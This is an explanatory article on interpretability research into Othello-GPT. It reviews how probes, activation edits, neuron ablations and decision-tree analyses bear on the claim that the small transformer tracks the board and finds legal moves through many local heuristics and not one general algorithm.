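# "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics": how a small transformer tracks an Othello board, and what that says about world models

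## Othello-GPT and the evidence that it represents the board

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. In July 2024, four researchers argued in an interim report that it does this with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules whose outputs add up to an answer. Each rule covers a small part of the board and is often but not always right. The researchers did not deny that the network represents the board, and they could not rule out that it also uses one short algorithm.

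This small network has become a standard test case in a dispute about language models. One view is that a network trained to predict the next word memorises surface statistics, which are correlations among words that do not reflect the process that produced them. The other is that it can build a world model, which *MetaOthello* (2026) defines as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. Some researchers require more, for example that the network treat two move lists alike when they lead to the same board. In Othello the hidden state is the board, which a short program can compute from the moves, so researchers can check claims about what the network represents against the right answer.

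### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Here a square's letter gives its row and its number gives its column. Four discs start in the middle, Black's on D4 and E5 and White's on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and flank at least one opposing disc, which means that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. Every flanked disc then flips to the player's colour. A player who cannot flank anything passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

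Suppose Black opens on C5. White's disc on D5 is between C5 and Black's disc on E5, so it turns black. White can answer on C4, C6 or E6. If White chooses C6, the disc on D5 lies on the diagonal between C6 and White's disc on E4, and it turns white again. The disc stays black after either of the other two replies.

The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, although D5 never appears in the list of moves. Changes like this make the task hard. The list shows directly which squares are occupied, since a disc never leaves the board, but who holds a square depends on what both players did around it, sometimes many moves after the disc was placed and from several squares away. Whether the next move is legal depends in turn on who holds which squares.

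### The model and its training

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues treated each Othello game as a sentence and each move as a word. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for every square except the four in the centre. Each word starts out as a random vector, so nothing in the input indicates that there is a board or that C4 lies below B4. They generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network only to predict the next move at every point. Strategy plays no part in this, because each move was picked evenly from the legal ones, and the best possible prediction therefore gives every legal move the same probability. Li and colleagues also trained a second version on human championship games, but most later work, including the 2024 report, concerns the version trained on random games.

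Othello-GPT is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with about 25 million parameters in eight layers (numbered 0 to 7). At each position in the move list, it keeps a vector of 512 numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector in two steps. First, eight attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. Then each neuron in a feed-forward block, or MLP, responds to some pattern in the updated vector and adds its own contribution. After layer 7, a linear map turns the vector into a score for each of the 60 moves.

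The trained network's first choice was illegal in only 0.01% of positions from games outside the training set, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. But checking only the first choice is a lenient test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measures the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves, which stays low for most of the game but climbs to 7.1% by move 58.

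The network could not simply have memorised its games, because Othello has far too many. Li and colleagues also tested this directly by retraining the network on 20 million games in which Black never opened on C5. Black has four possible opening moves, so this excluded a quarter of all possible games. The error rate on the normal test games was still only 0.02%. Different move orders can reach the same position, so some of the test boards may have come up in the training games. But the network receives only moves, and the sequences that open on C5 were not in its training data.

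The result also does not depend on one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2, on the same data, and all seven had error rates below 0.1%. When the models were trained on 20,000 games instead of the full set, their error rates were between 24% and 42%.

### Reading the board with probes

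Good predictions alone do not show what happens inside the network. To find out, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the finished network's activations as input. Here the probe takes the residual stream at some layer and predicts the state of one square. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's 512 numbers for each possible state and picks the state with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer, so it can combine its inputs in more complicated ways.

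Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes never got below 20% error at any layer, not much better than their roughly 27% error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes had an error of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

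The labels were the problem. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but labelled each square from the viewpoint of the player about to move, as mine, yours or empty. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own Othello networks and got nearly the same accuracies with the two kinds of label.

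While a disc stays black, its label alternates between "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is to move. If the network stores "mine" as a positive value along some direction in the residual stream and "yours" as a negative one, the sign for that disc changes at every move. A linear probe for "black" has a single fixed set of weights, so it can't use that direction to identify black discs across both players' turns. It can still identify empty squares, which probably explains the 75% accuracy. About half the squares are empty, so a probe that gets those right and guesses the colour of the others will be right about three times in four.

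A nonlinear probe can avoid the problem by combining the stored value with whose turn it is. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, suspected that the earlier nonlinear probes had learned to do this. To check, Nanda trained a linear probe for black and white on one player's turns only. It was almost perfect, and it also worked reasonably well on the other player's turns when its output was reversed. Relative labels are natural for the network because it has to predict moves for both players, and the flanking rule is the same for each with the colours swapped.

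The 2024 report depends on this linear result. The residual stream is the sum of everything the heads and neurons have added so far, and a linear probe's reading of that sum can be split into a contribution from each part. Researchers can therefore measure how much any single neuron pushed a given square towards "mine" or "yours", which they could not do with a nonlinear probe.

The linear directions that represent the board share structure. There are 192 of them, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) showed in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* that these directions can be built from a vector for each square and a vector for each label. Their structured probe also reaches 99% accuracy, with a little over half as many parameters as the separate linear probes.

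### How much the moves alone give away

A high score from a probe can still mislead, because simple features of the input may already predict much of the answer. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured how much by training classifiers on summaries of the moves that don't simulate flips, without access to the network. Given only the move number and the square's position, a classifier predicts the square's state with about 62% accuracy, where chance is 46%. The richest summary also records whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, and a classifier trained on it reaches 80% or 81% accuracy, depending on the labels.

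Garg then ran new probes on the original network, using 1,000 fresh random games, and measured how much of the gap between that floor and a perfect score each probe closed. A perfect score is the right ceiling because the moves fully determine the board.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black / white / empty | linear | 74.5% | 80% | below zero |
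| black / white / empty | nonlinear | 89.2% | 80% | 45% |
| mine / yours / empty | linear | 98.6% | 81% | 92% |

The original linear result is therefore no evidence that the network represents the board, since remembering who played where gives a better score. The nonlinear result on the old labels is weaker than it looked, although Garg trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did, and more training would have raised the score. The result on the relative labels holds up well, because closing 92% of the gap means that the network's activations reflect the effect of flips, the difficult part of the problem.

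The floor depends on what the summary includes. Garg points out that a summary that approximated flips by rules of thumb would score higher, and the probes would then close less of the gap. This qualification is important to the argument about heuristics because the 92% shows that the network does much more than ignore flips, but not whether it calculates them exactly or approximates them very well.

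### Changing the board

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it. For example, Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear probe could read most of the board from a single-layer version of Othello-GPT, but changing the network's representation of the board did not alter the predicted moves in the expected way.

Researchers used an intervention to test whether the network relies on its board representation. They stopped the network partway through a prediction, changed its activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and ran the remaining layers. If it does, its predictions should now be the legal moves in the altered position.

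Li and colleagues did this by gradient descent, changing the residual stream in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for one chosen square changed to the new colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also use information from before the change and partly undo it. They counted as errors both the legal moves that the network missed and the illegal moves that it predicted instead. Judged against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. They also tried 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is stronger evidence, because the network cannot have learned what to do on such boards from any game in its training data.

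Gradient descent could push the network into a state that it would never enter by itself. Linear probes allow a simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the residual stream at each layer, the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" on the chosen square. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, so this edit works as well as gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction erases a disc, and this left 0.02 errors. Lee and colleagues got errors close to zero even when they changed several squares at once, but they searched for the best edit strength separately for each test position, which makes the edit look more effective than it is.

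Edits like these can fail even when probes read the board accurately. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks of the same size on simplified versions of Othello. In one version, a player may place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, and nothing ever flips. Probes can read the board from that network, but they do equally well on the bare list of moves. Edits along the probes' directions fail, even though the legal moves still depend on colour, but an edit fitted to one fixed move number did work. Under the standard rules, probes can read the board and all three of the paper's editing methods succeed.

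### From moves to board, and from board to moves

The edits also show roughly where in the network the board matters. Brodjian and colleagues found that edits at a single point work best after layers 3 and 4 and fail from layer 5 onwards. Hazineh and colleagues likewise found that edits in the last two layers have no effect, although probes read the board there about as accurately as anywhere. The network seems to have finished using the board representation by that depth.

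This fits a two-stage account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes as the common reading of the earlier work. In this account, the network first turns the list of moves into a board, then turns the board into a set of legal moves. Nanda described the probe as a checkpoint between the two stages because it lets researchers study each one separately. However, Nanda and colleagues found that the stages can overlap, because late in the game the network sometimes computes the legal moves before its board is fully correct.

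The evidence so far doesn't explain how the network carries out either stage. A probe reads the board after the network has computed it, and an edit overwrites it, so neither method shows how the network computed it. The board in the middle layers could come from a single compact procedure for flipping discs, or from thousands of local rules that are each sometimes wrong but mostly correct one another. Similarly, in the second stage, the network might apply one general test for flanking to every empty square, or it might have separate detectors for separate squares and lines.

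## How the model works out who holds each square

The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied but not who holds them, so the network's first stage can compute occupancy more easily than ownership. "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" (2024) traces most of a circuit for occupancy. For ownership, it traces one local rule in detail and conjectures that many similar rules compute the rest.

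### Which squares are empty

The network processes the newest move differently from older ones. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note that accompanies the 2024 report, traces both cases through layer 0.

The input token for the newest move names the square just taken. Layer 0 also appears to have one "move detector" neuron for each of the 60 playable squares, which fires (gives a clearly positive output) only when a player has just taken that square. The detector for B3 is L0N1442, neuron 1442 in layer 0. When it fires, it pushes the residual stream away from the probe's direction for "B3 is empty", and the push is more than 100 times the average size for neurons in that layer. The B3 token's own vector activates the detector almost by itself. It isn't clear why the network needs the detectors, since the token vector could point away from "empty" without them. "OthelloGPT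 learned a bag of heuristics" suggests that the network has spare capacity and stores the fact twice.

Information about older moves has to come through the attention heads. Head 0.2 (head 2 in layer 0) copies the previous move to the current position, where it pushes the square played towards "not empty". Head 0.3 does the same for the move before that. The author checked head 0.2 by hand in 20 more games and head 0.3 in several. For moves further back, the note has only a conjecture: heads 0.0 and 0.7 attend to moves an odd number of steps back and head 0.6 to moves an even number back, so together they could cover the whole game. According to the 2024 report, the network uses this circuit throughout a test set of 50 games, although the researchers did not check whether it has other methods too.

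Wong (2025), in *othello gpt 1*, found something similar in a smaller network, which has eight layers and 6 million parameters and plays on a six-by-six board. A linear probe can identify which squares are empty after a single attention layer. Wong also found a head in layer 2 that mostly deals with one square, D5. If a player has taken D5, the head attends to that move and writes "D5 is not empty". Otherwise it attends to the start of the game and writes "D5 is empty". Wong could not explain why the network would recompute this two layers after it was first available.

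### A rule for one column

The main example of how the model computes ownership comes from a second note by the same author, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. The author looked for a position where the probe's reading of a square changes between two layers, and found one early in a game, just after a player has taken A4. After layer 0, the probe gives "mine" and "yours" about equal probability for C4. After layer 1, it correctly reads "yours". Most of the change comes from the MLP in layer 1, and the neuron L1N421 contributes about 37% of the total.

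When a player has just taken A4, at the top of column 4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, neuron L1N421 pushes the model towards labelling B4, C4 and D4 "yours". The labels are relative to the player about to move, so if Black has just played A4, "yours" means black. The rule is therefore a guess that the disc on A4 has captured the discs below it.

The signal that switches L1N421 on comes partly from the A4 token and partly from L0N260, the move detector for A4. The check that B4 is occupied works through a double negative:

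1. When a player takes A4, another layer-0 neuron, L0N377, fires by default. It sends L1N421 a negative signal that outweighs the positive one from L0N260, so L1N421 stays off.
2. If B4 is already in the move list, heads 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 carry a strong negative signal from that earlier move to the current position. This switches L0N377 off.
3. With L0N377 off, nothing blocks L1N421, and it can fire.

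The three heads attend to earlier moves in much the same pattern whether or not B4 is among them, but they copy a large negative value only from the B4 token. In the 50 test games, L0N377 fires in exactly the five where a player took A4 before anyone had taken B4. L1N421 also stays off in a sixth game, where C4 was empty. "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" presumes that a similar mechanism checks C4 but does not trace it. D4 needs no check because it is one of the starting squares.

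The rule tests whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them, so it can be wrong. Suppose again that Black plays A4. The table gives two possible positions, and L1N421's rule applies in both.

| | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1, before A4 | white | white | black |
| Position 1, after A4 | black ("yours") | black ("yours") | black ("yours") |
| Position 2, before A4 | white | black | white |
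| Position 2, after A4 | black ("yours") | black ("yours") | white ("mine") |
| Direction of L1N421's push | "yours" | "yours" | "yours" |

In position 1, the new disc on A4 and the black disc on D4 flank two white discs, which both flip. All three squares now hold black discs, and the rule is right about each. In position 2, the black disc on C4 ends the line early, so only B4 flips. D4 stays white, which makes it "mine" for White, but the neuron still pushes it towards "yours".

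The errors found in the test games affect B4 and C4. A player can play A4 by capturing along row A or a diagonal, which leaves the rest of column 4 unchanged. In seven of the 50 games, B4 or C4 was occupied but still "mine" after A4, and L1N421 fired anyway. In all seven, the probe still read the right label by layer 4. In one game, it read C4 as "yours" after layer 1, gave no clear label after layer 2 and read "mine" after layer 3.

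These seven games also show that L1N421 is only one of several influences. In two of them, the probe already gave the wrong label after layer 0, before L1N421 had acted, so something else was also pushing toward that label. In another, the probe read C4 correctly after layer 1 even though L1N421 had just fired. The note does not identify the components that correct the errors. A full account of the computation would need to include them, because rough guesses produce an accurate board only if the wrong ones are corrected.

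### How far the example reaches

The rule explains a modest part of the change in C4's reading, even in the case that led to the rule's discovery. About 60% of L1N421's activation there comes from the signal that a player has taken A4, so the author credits the rule with 20–25% of the change. Two more neurons, L1N1845 and L1N865, account for another 30%. Both fire rarely, and both push several squares below A4 towards "yours", so the network seems to have overlapping rules for the same column. These figures measure how much each neuron adds along the probe's direction. The author does not report switching L1N421 off to see how the final board or the predicted moves would change.

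The rule also does not apply to other parts of the board. A capture down column 5 has the same shape as a capture down column 4, but L1N421 does not respond to it, so the network must handle it with other neurons. This is the main reason to call the rule a heuristic rather than an application of a general procedure for flipping discs. "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" proposes that the network builds the whole board from a very large number of such rules, and leaves that claim for later work to test.

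L1N421 may also be easier to interpret than most of the network. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a separate six-by-six model, replaced its MLPs with sparse substitutes, in which few units are active at a time, and checked how well simple rules about the game predict when each unit is active. In layer 0, 58.1% of the units match a rule almost perfectly, but only 1.8% do in layer 5. Part of the decline may come from the list of facts Zhang used to write the rules, since 13–20% of the units seem to depend on something the list leaves out. Still, a simple rule in layer 1 is weak evidence that the later layers, which correct the early guesses, consist of equally simple rules.

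### Readings that rise and fall

If the network works out the board by combining many fallible rules, its estimate for a square should fluctuate before it settles. "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" looked for this by applying the linear probe after every layer and plotting the probability that each square is "yours". Across layers 0 to 4, the probability for a square often rises and then falls, or the reverse. This happens across games and at different stages of play. The board is mostly settled around layer 5.

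But the researchers trained their probe only on the residual stream at layer 6. If the network stores the board in slightly different directions in earlier layers, the probe will misread those layers, and some of the wavering will come from the probe rather than the network. They acknowledged that separate probes for each layer might give somewhat different results. Wong trained separate probes for the six-by-six model and found that accuracy improves over roughly the first five layers. This supports a gradual computation, but an average over all squares cannot show whether the reading for any one square reverses between layers.

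A compact procedure that starts with a rough estimate and refines it would also produce readings that change direction, so even real reversals would not show that the network uses a bag of heuristics. The reversals do count against the simpler idea that the network works out each square once and never revises the result.

### Why the network cannot replay the game

Othello-GPT cannot track the board by updating it after each move, as a person or a short program would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

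The order in which a transformer computes limits how far it can track the board by updating it move by move. Attention in a given layer can read earlier positions, but only what the layers below it have produced there. At move 20, for example, layer 3 can use only the output of layers 0 to 2 for moves 1 to 19. If the network finishes its board in layer 5 at every position, the finished board for move 19 isn't available to move 20 until layer 6, when the board for move 20 should already be finished. Each update that builds on a previous one takes at least one more layer, so eight layers leave room for only a short chain of updates.

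Wong reached the same limit with a six-by-six board. Updating the board one move at a time would take 31 layers, but about five were enough in practice, so the network must work on many moves in parallel. Wong's probes might suggest step-by-step updating, but they do not show that the network computes the current board from the previous one. Linear probes can read the previous board almost as well as the current one, and Wong also trained probes for the squares that the last move captured. Together, the previous board and the captures determine the current board. However, two successive boards differ only on the new square and the flipped discs, so a network that represents one board already has most of the information needed for the other.

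A reader who commented on the 2024 report argued further that any information the network uses from earlier positions must be unfinished. To work out which discs a move captures, the network has to know who owned them beforehand, which depends on earlier captures. A single component that decided all the flips would need its own earlier results as input, so the network can't rely on one. The commenter suggested that "unfinished" information in Othello-GPT seems to be information that is probably true but not certain. L1N421's output fits this description, as does Wong's idea that the network might first mark every square that a move could have captured and then narrow the set down over the next few layers.

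On this view, local guesses are a sensible solution for a network of this shape, not a sign that training failed to find a better one. The commenter also doubted that rules that apply anywhere on the board would be simpler, because the network would still have to run the same check at every location within a single pass. That might use as much of the network's capacity as separate neurons for each location. If so, L1N421's failure to carry over to other columns is weaker evidence than it first appears.

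The depth limit firmly rules out replaying the game one move at a time. The inference that the model therefore uses heuristics is less certain, because the limit doesn't rule out every compact way of computing the board in parallel. The commenter presented the argument as a rough one. One alternative the commenter considered was to finish one half of the board before starting on the other, which would leave much of the network idle whenever play stayed in one half. Other schemes may exist, and whether a large set of parallel rules can itself have one short description is a separate question.

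### Rebuilding the board from proposed parts

An explanation of the computation should let us rebuild the board from the parts it describes. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tried to do this with two parts, one that carries old colours forward and one that flips discs.

Maar called the first part the "previous color circuit". It uses a square's colour at earlier moves as evidence of its colour now. The labels "mine" and "yours" swap meaning every turn, but a head that attends only to one player's moves avoids this problem because the labels have the same meaning at all those positions. Maar credits Hazineh and colleagues with discovering such heads, and heads 0.0, 0.6 and 0.7 have this attention pattern.

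The circuit's overall accuracy was 81.8%, far better than guessing but well below the 99% or so that linear probes reach on the finished board. Garg's classifiers achieved a similar 80% or 81% from a summary of the moves that ignores flips, though the tests differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Carrying old colours forward seems to give a good first estimate but leaves much of the harder work of tracking captures still to do.

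Maar wrote a family of exact rules for the captures. Each rule has a square, a direction and a number of discs. It holds when the square is "yours" and that many "mine" discs in that direction have to flip before the line reaches it. Unlike L1N421's rule, these rules depend on who owns the discs in between. Maar matched neurons to rules by comparing each neuron's average activation when a rule holds with its average when the rule does not. A difference above about 0.17 suggests that the neuron is on in one case and off in the other, because the network's activation function can dip only about 0.17 below zero.

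Maar then tried to reproduce the flips with the matching neurons alone, but failed. This is evidence against the simplest version of the heuristics account, in which each flip comes from a few neurons that each detect one exact capture, and weaker evidence against the account in general. A neuron could contribute a little to many captures without matching any single rule well enough to pass the threshold. L1N421's activation doesn't depend on ownership, and its function overlaps with that of at least two other neurons, so a search for exact rules could easily underestimate the role of neurons like it. But the central conjecture still lacks its most important demonstration, a board assembled from known rules.

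### Shared structure in the finished board

The model's internal board is more orderly than the rules found so far. Lee and colleagues built the 192 probe directions from square vectors and label vectors, and also compared the square vectors with the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belong to adjacent squares, and most of the others belong to squares on the same row, column or diagonal. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are.

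Some of this order comes from the method. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on real Othello positions but replaced the network's activations with random codes, the distances still explained 24% of the variation. The rest seems to reflect how Othello-GPT stores the board. The structured probe was 99% accurate, while a standard compression of the ordinary linear probes to the same number of parameters was only 85% accurate, so the shared structure is not just a sign that the directions are easy to compress.

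None of this conflicts with the heuristics account, because the vectors describe where the network stores "C4 is yours", not how it works that out. L1N421 can write along directions that share structure with all the other directions and still respond only to A4. Many local rules or one general flipping procedure could write the same 192 directions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network combines square and label vectors the way their probe does, and they leave open how the structure relates to the network's mechanisms. Local rules might contribute to the similarity between neighbouring squares, since a neuron like L1N421 writes to several squares in a line at once.

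## How the model picks out the legal moves

The second stage turns the board into a score for each move. The 2024 report breaks the flanking rule down into board patterns. Each pattern is a straight line that starts with an empty square, continues with one or more "yours" discs and ends with a "mine" disc. For example, a move on C5 is legal if C5 is empty, D5 is "yours" and E5 is "mine".

### How many patterns there are

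A separate detector for each line is practical only if there are few enough patterns, and the shape of the board determines how many there are.

C5 has five squares below it, D5 to H5. A run of opposing discs in that direction can be one to four discs long, because the last disc in the line has to be the player's own. This gives four patterns. In general, a square with *d* squares beyond it in some direction has max(*d* − 1, 0) patterns in that direction. Adding up all eight directions gives these totals:

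| Squares | Number of squares | Patterns for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 4 | 18 | 72 |
| Other edge squares | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| Second ring | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Third ring | 12 | 17 | 204 |
| Centre | 4 | 19 | 76 |

The sum is 1,036, which matches the 2024 report. But nobody can play on the four centre squares, so only 960 patterns can make a move legal. The 2024 report gives neither this breakdown nor the lower figure, although its range of 15 to 18 patterns per square fits only the 60 playable squares. Both totals are small compared with the network's 16,384 MLP neurons (2,048 in each layer).

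Unlike the rule behind L1N421, which infers who owns a disc and is sometimes wrong, these patterns are exact. When the board is correct, a move is legal if and only if it has at least one pattern. A complete set of 960 perfect detectors would therefore apply the rules of Othello exactly. The rules in this stage are local, but they fail only if the neurons detect the patterns imperfectly or the network combines their outputs badly.

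### Neurons that respond to patterns

Nanda found an early candidate, the neuron L5N1393. It seemed to respond when C1 was empty, D2 was "yours" and E3 was "mine", a diagonal that makes C1 legal. (Nanda numbers the columns from 0, so the original labels differ.) Almost all of the neuron's high activations came from boards with this diagonal, but the neuron stayed off on some boards that had it.

The 2024 report looked for such neurons systematically. The researchers counted an MLP neuron as "on" when its activation exceeded a threshold, then checked how closely this matched the presence of any pattern from a given group on 60,000 boards. They scored the match with F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of boards where the neuron is on that contain one of the patterns, and recall is the share of boards containing one of the patterns where the neuron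 is on. An F1 above 0.99 requires both to be above 0.98. L5N1393 has high precision for its diagonal but lower recall.

The search found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, mostly in the second half of the network. The researchers counted a neuron only if all its patterns make the same move legal. Without this condition, a neuron that is always on would count as a detector of "some pattern is present somewhere", because nearly every position has a legal move.

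In layers 4 to 6, these neurons cover 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.9 and dropped the single-move condition. If both percentages are out of 1,036 patterns, coverage of the patterns that can actually occur would be higher, at about 81% and 98%.

Coverage does not show how specialized the neurons are. A neuron that responded to all 16 patterns for one edge square would count as covering all 16, even though it would only indicate that the move is legal. It might be using a result that other components had already computed. A high F1 also doesn't show that the network uses the neuron.

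### Switching the neurons off

The researchers tested whether the network uses these pattern neurons by ablating each one in games that contained one of its patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the neuron's move by 1.5% on average and raised the probability of each other move by 0.03%. These figures seem to be percentage points, since gains of 0.03 for each of the 59 other moves add up to roughly what the neuron's move loses.

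Pattern neurons in layer 7 do the opposite. Ablating one raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons normally lower that probability. The 2024 report suggests that this comes from the training data, in which every legal move is equally likely. A move legal along three lines could set off more detectors than a move legal along one, and adding up their outputs would then make it too likely. Suppression in the last layer could even out the scores. The 2024 report does not test whether the suppression is stronger for moves with several supporting lines.

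An average effect of 1.5 points is small, but it would probably be small even if the neurons matter, because several neurons can support the same move. In the games that Nanda examined, legal moves had log-probabilities of about −2 and illegal ones about −11, which makes a legal move roughly 8,000 times as likely. Losing one source of support will rarely close a gap that size. Training also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages it to develop backups. Nanda saw signs of this in the last MLP layer (layer 7), which lowered one move's score, but by less when Nanda altered other parts of the network. Layer 7 may therefore hide some of the damage from ablations in earlier layers.

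The ablations are evidence that pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 raise the scores of their own moves on average. They do not show that these neurons together account for the network's choice of legal moves. They also can't distinguish a neuron that detects one line from a neuron that supports the move whichever line makes it legal.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, which shares two authors with the 2024 report, addresses both problems. For each MLP neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from a series of yes-or-no questions about the position. The questions can concern the state of any square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. Each prediction uses at most four questions.

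In layer 5, the decision trees explain more than 70% of the variation in activation (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. They also outperform a linear model restricted to a few features. This suggests that many neurons respond to combinations of facts, as a pattern detector would, rather than to a weighted sum of separate facts.

The four-question limit probably accounts for some of the other neurons. A pattern with one opposing disc involves three squares, and each additional disc adds another, so a tree with four questions can fully check only runs of one or two discs. Of the 960 usable patterns, 428 have three or more. Long runs may be rare enough that a tree can score well without checking them, but a neuron that responds mainly to long runs would look less rule-like than it is. The paper acknowledges this limit, and also that some neurons may respond to continuous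 quantities or work only in groups.

The 1,135 layer-5 neurons below the threshold are not evidence for either a general algorithm or a bag of heuristics. But the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis is about the whole computation. Simple rules fit best in layers 5 and 6, and even in layer 5 they describe fewer than half the neurons well. The other neurons could be computing something less local.

The researchers then tested whether the rules capture what the well-described neurons do for the network. When they replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, in several layers at once, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. So the network relies on these neurons, and the trees reproduce most of what they contribute. But the test falls far short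 of rebuilding the second stage out of rules, because it left all the poorly described neurons in place. The trees also received the true board rather than the network's own version of it, so errors in that version could not affect their outputs.

A more targeted experiment compared two ways of making the same move legal. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose a diagonal pattern and a row or column pattern, each with one opposing disc. They randomly picked one as the target and used the other as the control. They then used the trees to find every neuron that responds to the target pattern and switched those neurons off all at once. If the neurons detect that specific line, the move should lose much more probability when the target pattern makes it legal than when the control pattern does.

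| Measure | Squares | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | all 60 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Share of cases below 10% of original probability | 48 outer squares | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Share of cases below 1% of original probability | all 60 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Share of cases below 1% of original probability | 48 outer squares | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

On the strictest measure, the drop is about four times as large for the target pattern as for the control pattern over all 60 squares, and about ten times as large without the 12 squares around the centre. The researchers excluded those 12 after seeing weaker results there. Both ratios support the claim that the neurons respond to particular lines. The smaller drop for the control pattern suggests that some of the neurons also help detect other lines to the same square.

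But even on the outer squares, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability in 92% of cases. In 99.8% of the target cases, no illegal move displaced a legal one from the top of the ranking. The paper concludes that the network also predicts these moves in ways that the method misses. These could be additional local rules, backups from dropout training or a more general mechanism, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

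### Scores that form before the board is finished

The network partly distinguishes legal from illegal moves very early on, whereas the account so far assumes that it finishes computing the board before checking it for patterns. The 2024 report showed this with the logit lens, which applies the network's final map from residual stream to move scores after every layer, as if the network stopped there. The scores of legal moves rise gradually across the layers, while those of illegal moves fall.

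Illegal moves next to an occupied square tend to score higher than other illegal moves. The researchers suspect that the network uses a rough rule that a move needs a neighbouring disc. Every legal move meets this condition, but some illegal moves do too.

The researchers also found "clock neurons", such as L0N18, which respond to the move number almost regardless of the moves played. Corners can't be legal in the first few moves and are more often legal late in the game, so clock neurons could lower the scores of corners early and raise them late. Both rules would be heuristics in the full sense, since neither depends on who owns the discs and both can be wrong. The researchers did not establish how the network actually uses these neurons.

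Nanda found another sign of overlap in layer 4. Some of its most active neurons at first seemed to mark squares as empty, which was puzzling because the network can compute that almost immediately. But their outputs matched the directions that set the final move scores more closely than they matched the directions for empty squares. Some neurons therefore appear to promote moves directly while the network is still computing the board state.

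Nanda and colleagues measured the order of the two stages. For each position, they found the first layer at which the probe reads all 64 squares correctly and the first at which the logit lens ranks every legal move above every illegal one. From about move 30, the moves are sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this becomes more common as the game goes on.

The network may not need all 64 squares to find the legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with looser standards, requiring only 90% of the board or only the squares that make each legal move playable. The network still sometimes found the legal moves before it had worked out the required squares.

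The researchers suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game. Few squares are still empty, and a growing share of them are legal, so knowing which squares are empty already gives much of the answer. Yet the network still uses its internal board. When the researchers edited discs on that board in 1,000 positions after move 30, the network averaged 0.112 errors judged against the altered board, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network may make an early estimate by a shortcut and use the board to refine it, or it may run both methods side by side.

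By the last layer, the network needs little of what it has computed. Maar found that removing most of the layer-6 residual stream at the last step raises the error rate only from 0.007% to 0.061%. This fits the earlier finding that editing the network's representation of the board in the last two layers has no effect.

### Where the model goes wrong

The 2024 report suggested that the network's rare illegal predictions might come from unusual cases that its rules handle badly. In Garg's 2026 data from 1,000 random games, the network's first choice was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions (99.94%). After a pass, it was legal 98.67% of the time, an error rate more than 20 times as high.

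The move list doesn't mark passes, so the only sign of one is that the same player moves twice in a row. To work out that a pass is due, the network would have to find that one player has no legal moves and then check for the other player's, all within eight layers. Passes also break the rule that odd-numbered moves belong to Black and even-numbered ones to White. Some of the attention heads that help to track ownership attend to every second move, so after a pass they would mix up the two players' moves.

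This is the kind of rare case the 2024 report refers to, and a shortcut based on odd and even moves is a plausible cause. But the failure is weak evidence for a bag of heuristics, because a compact procedure that used the same shortcut to decide whose turn it is would fail in the same positions.

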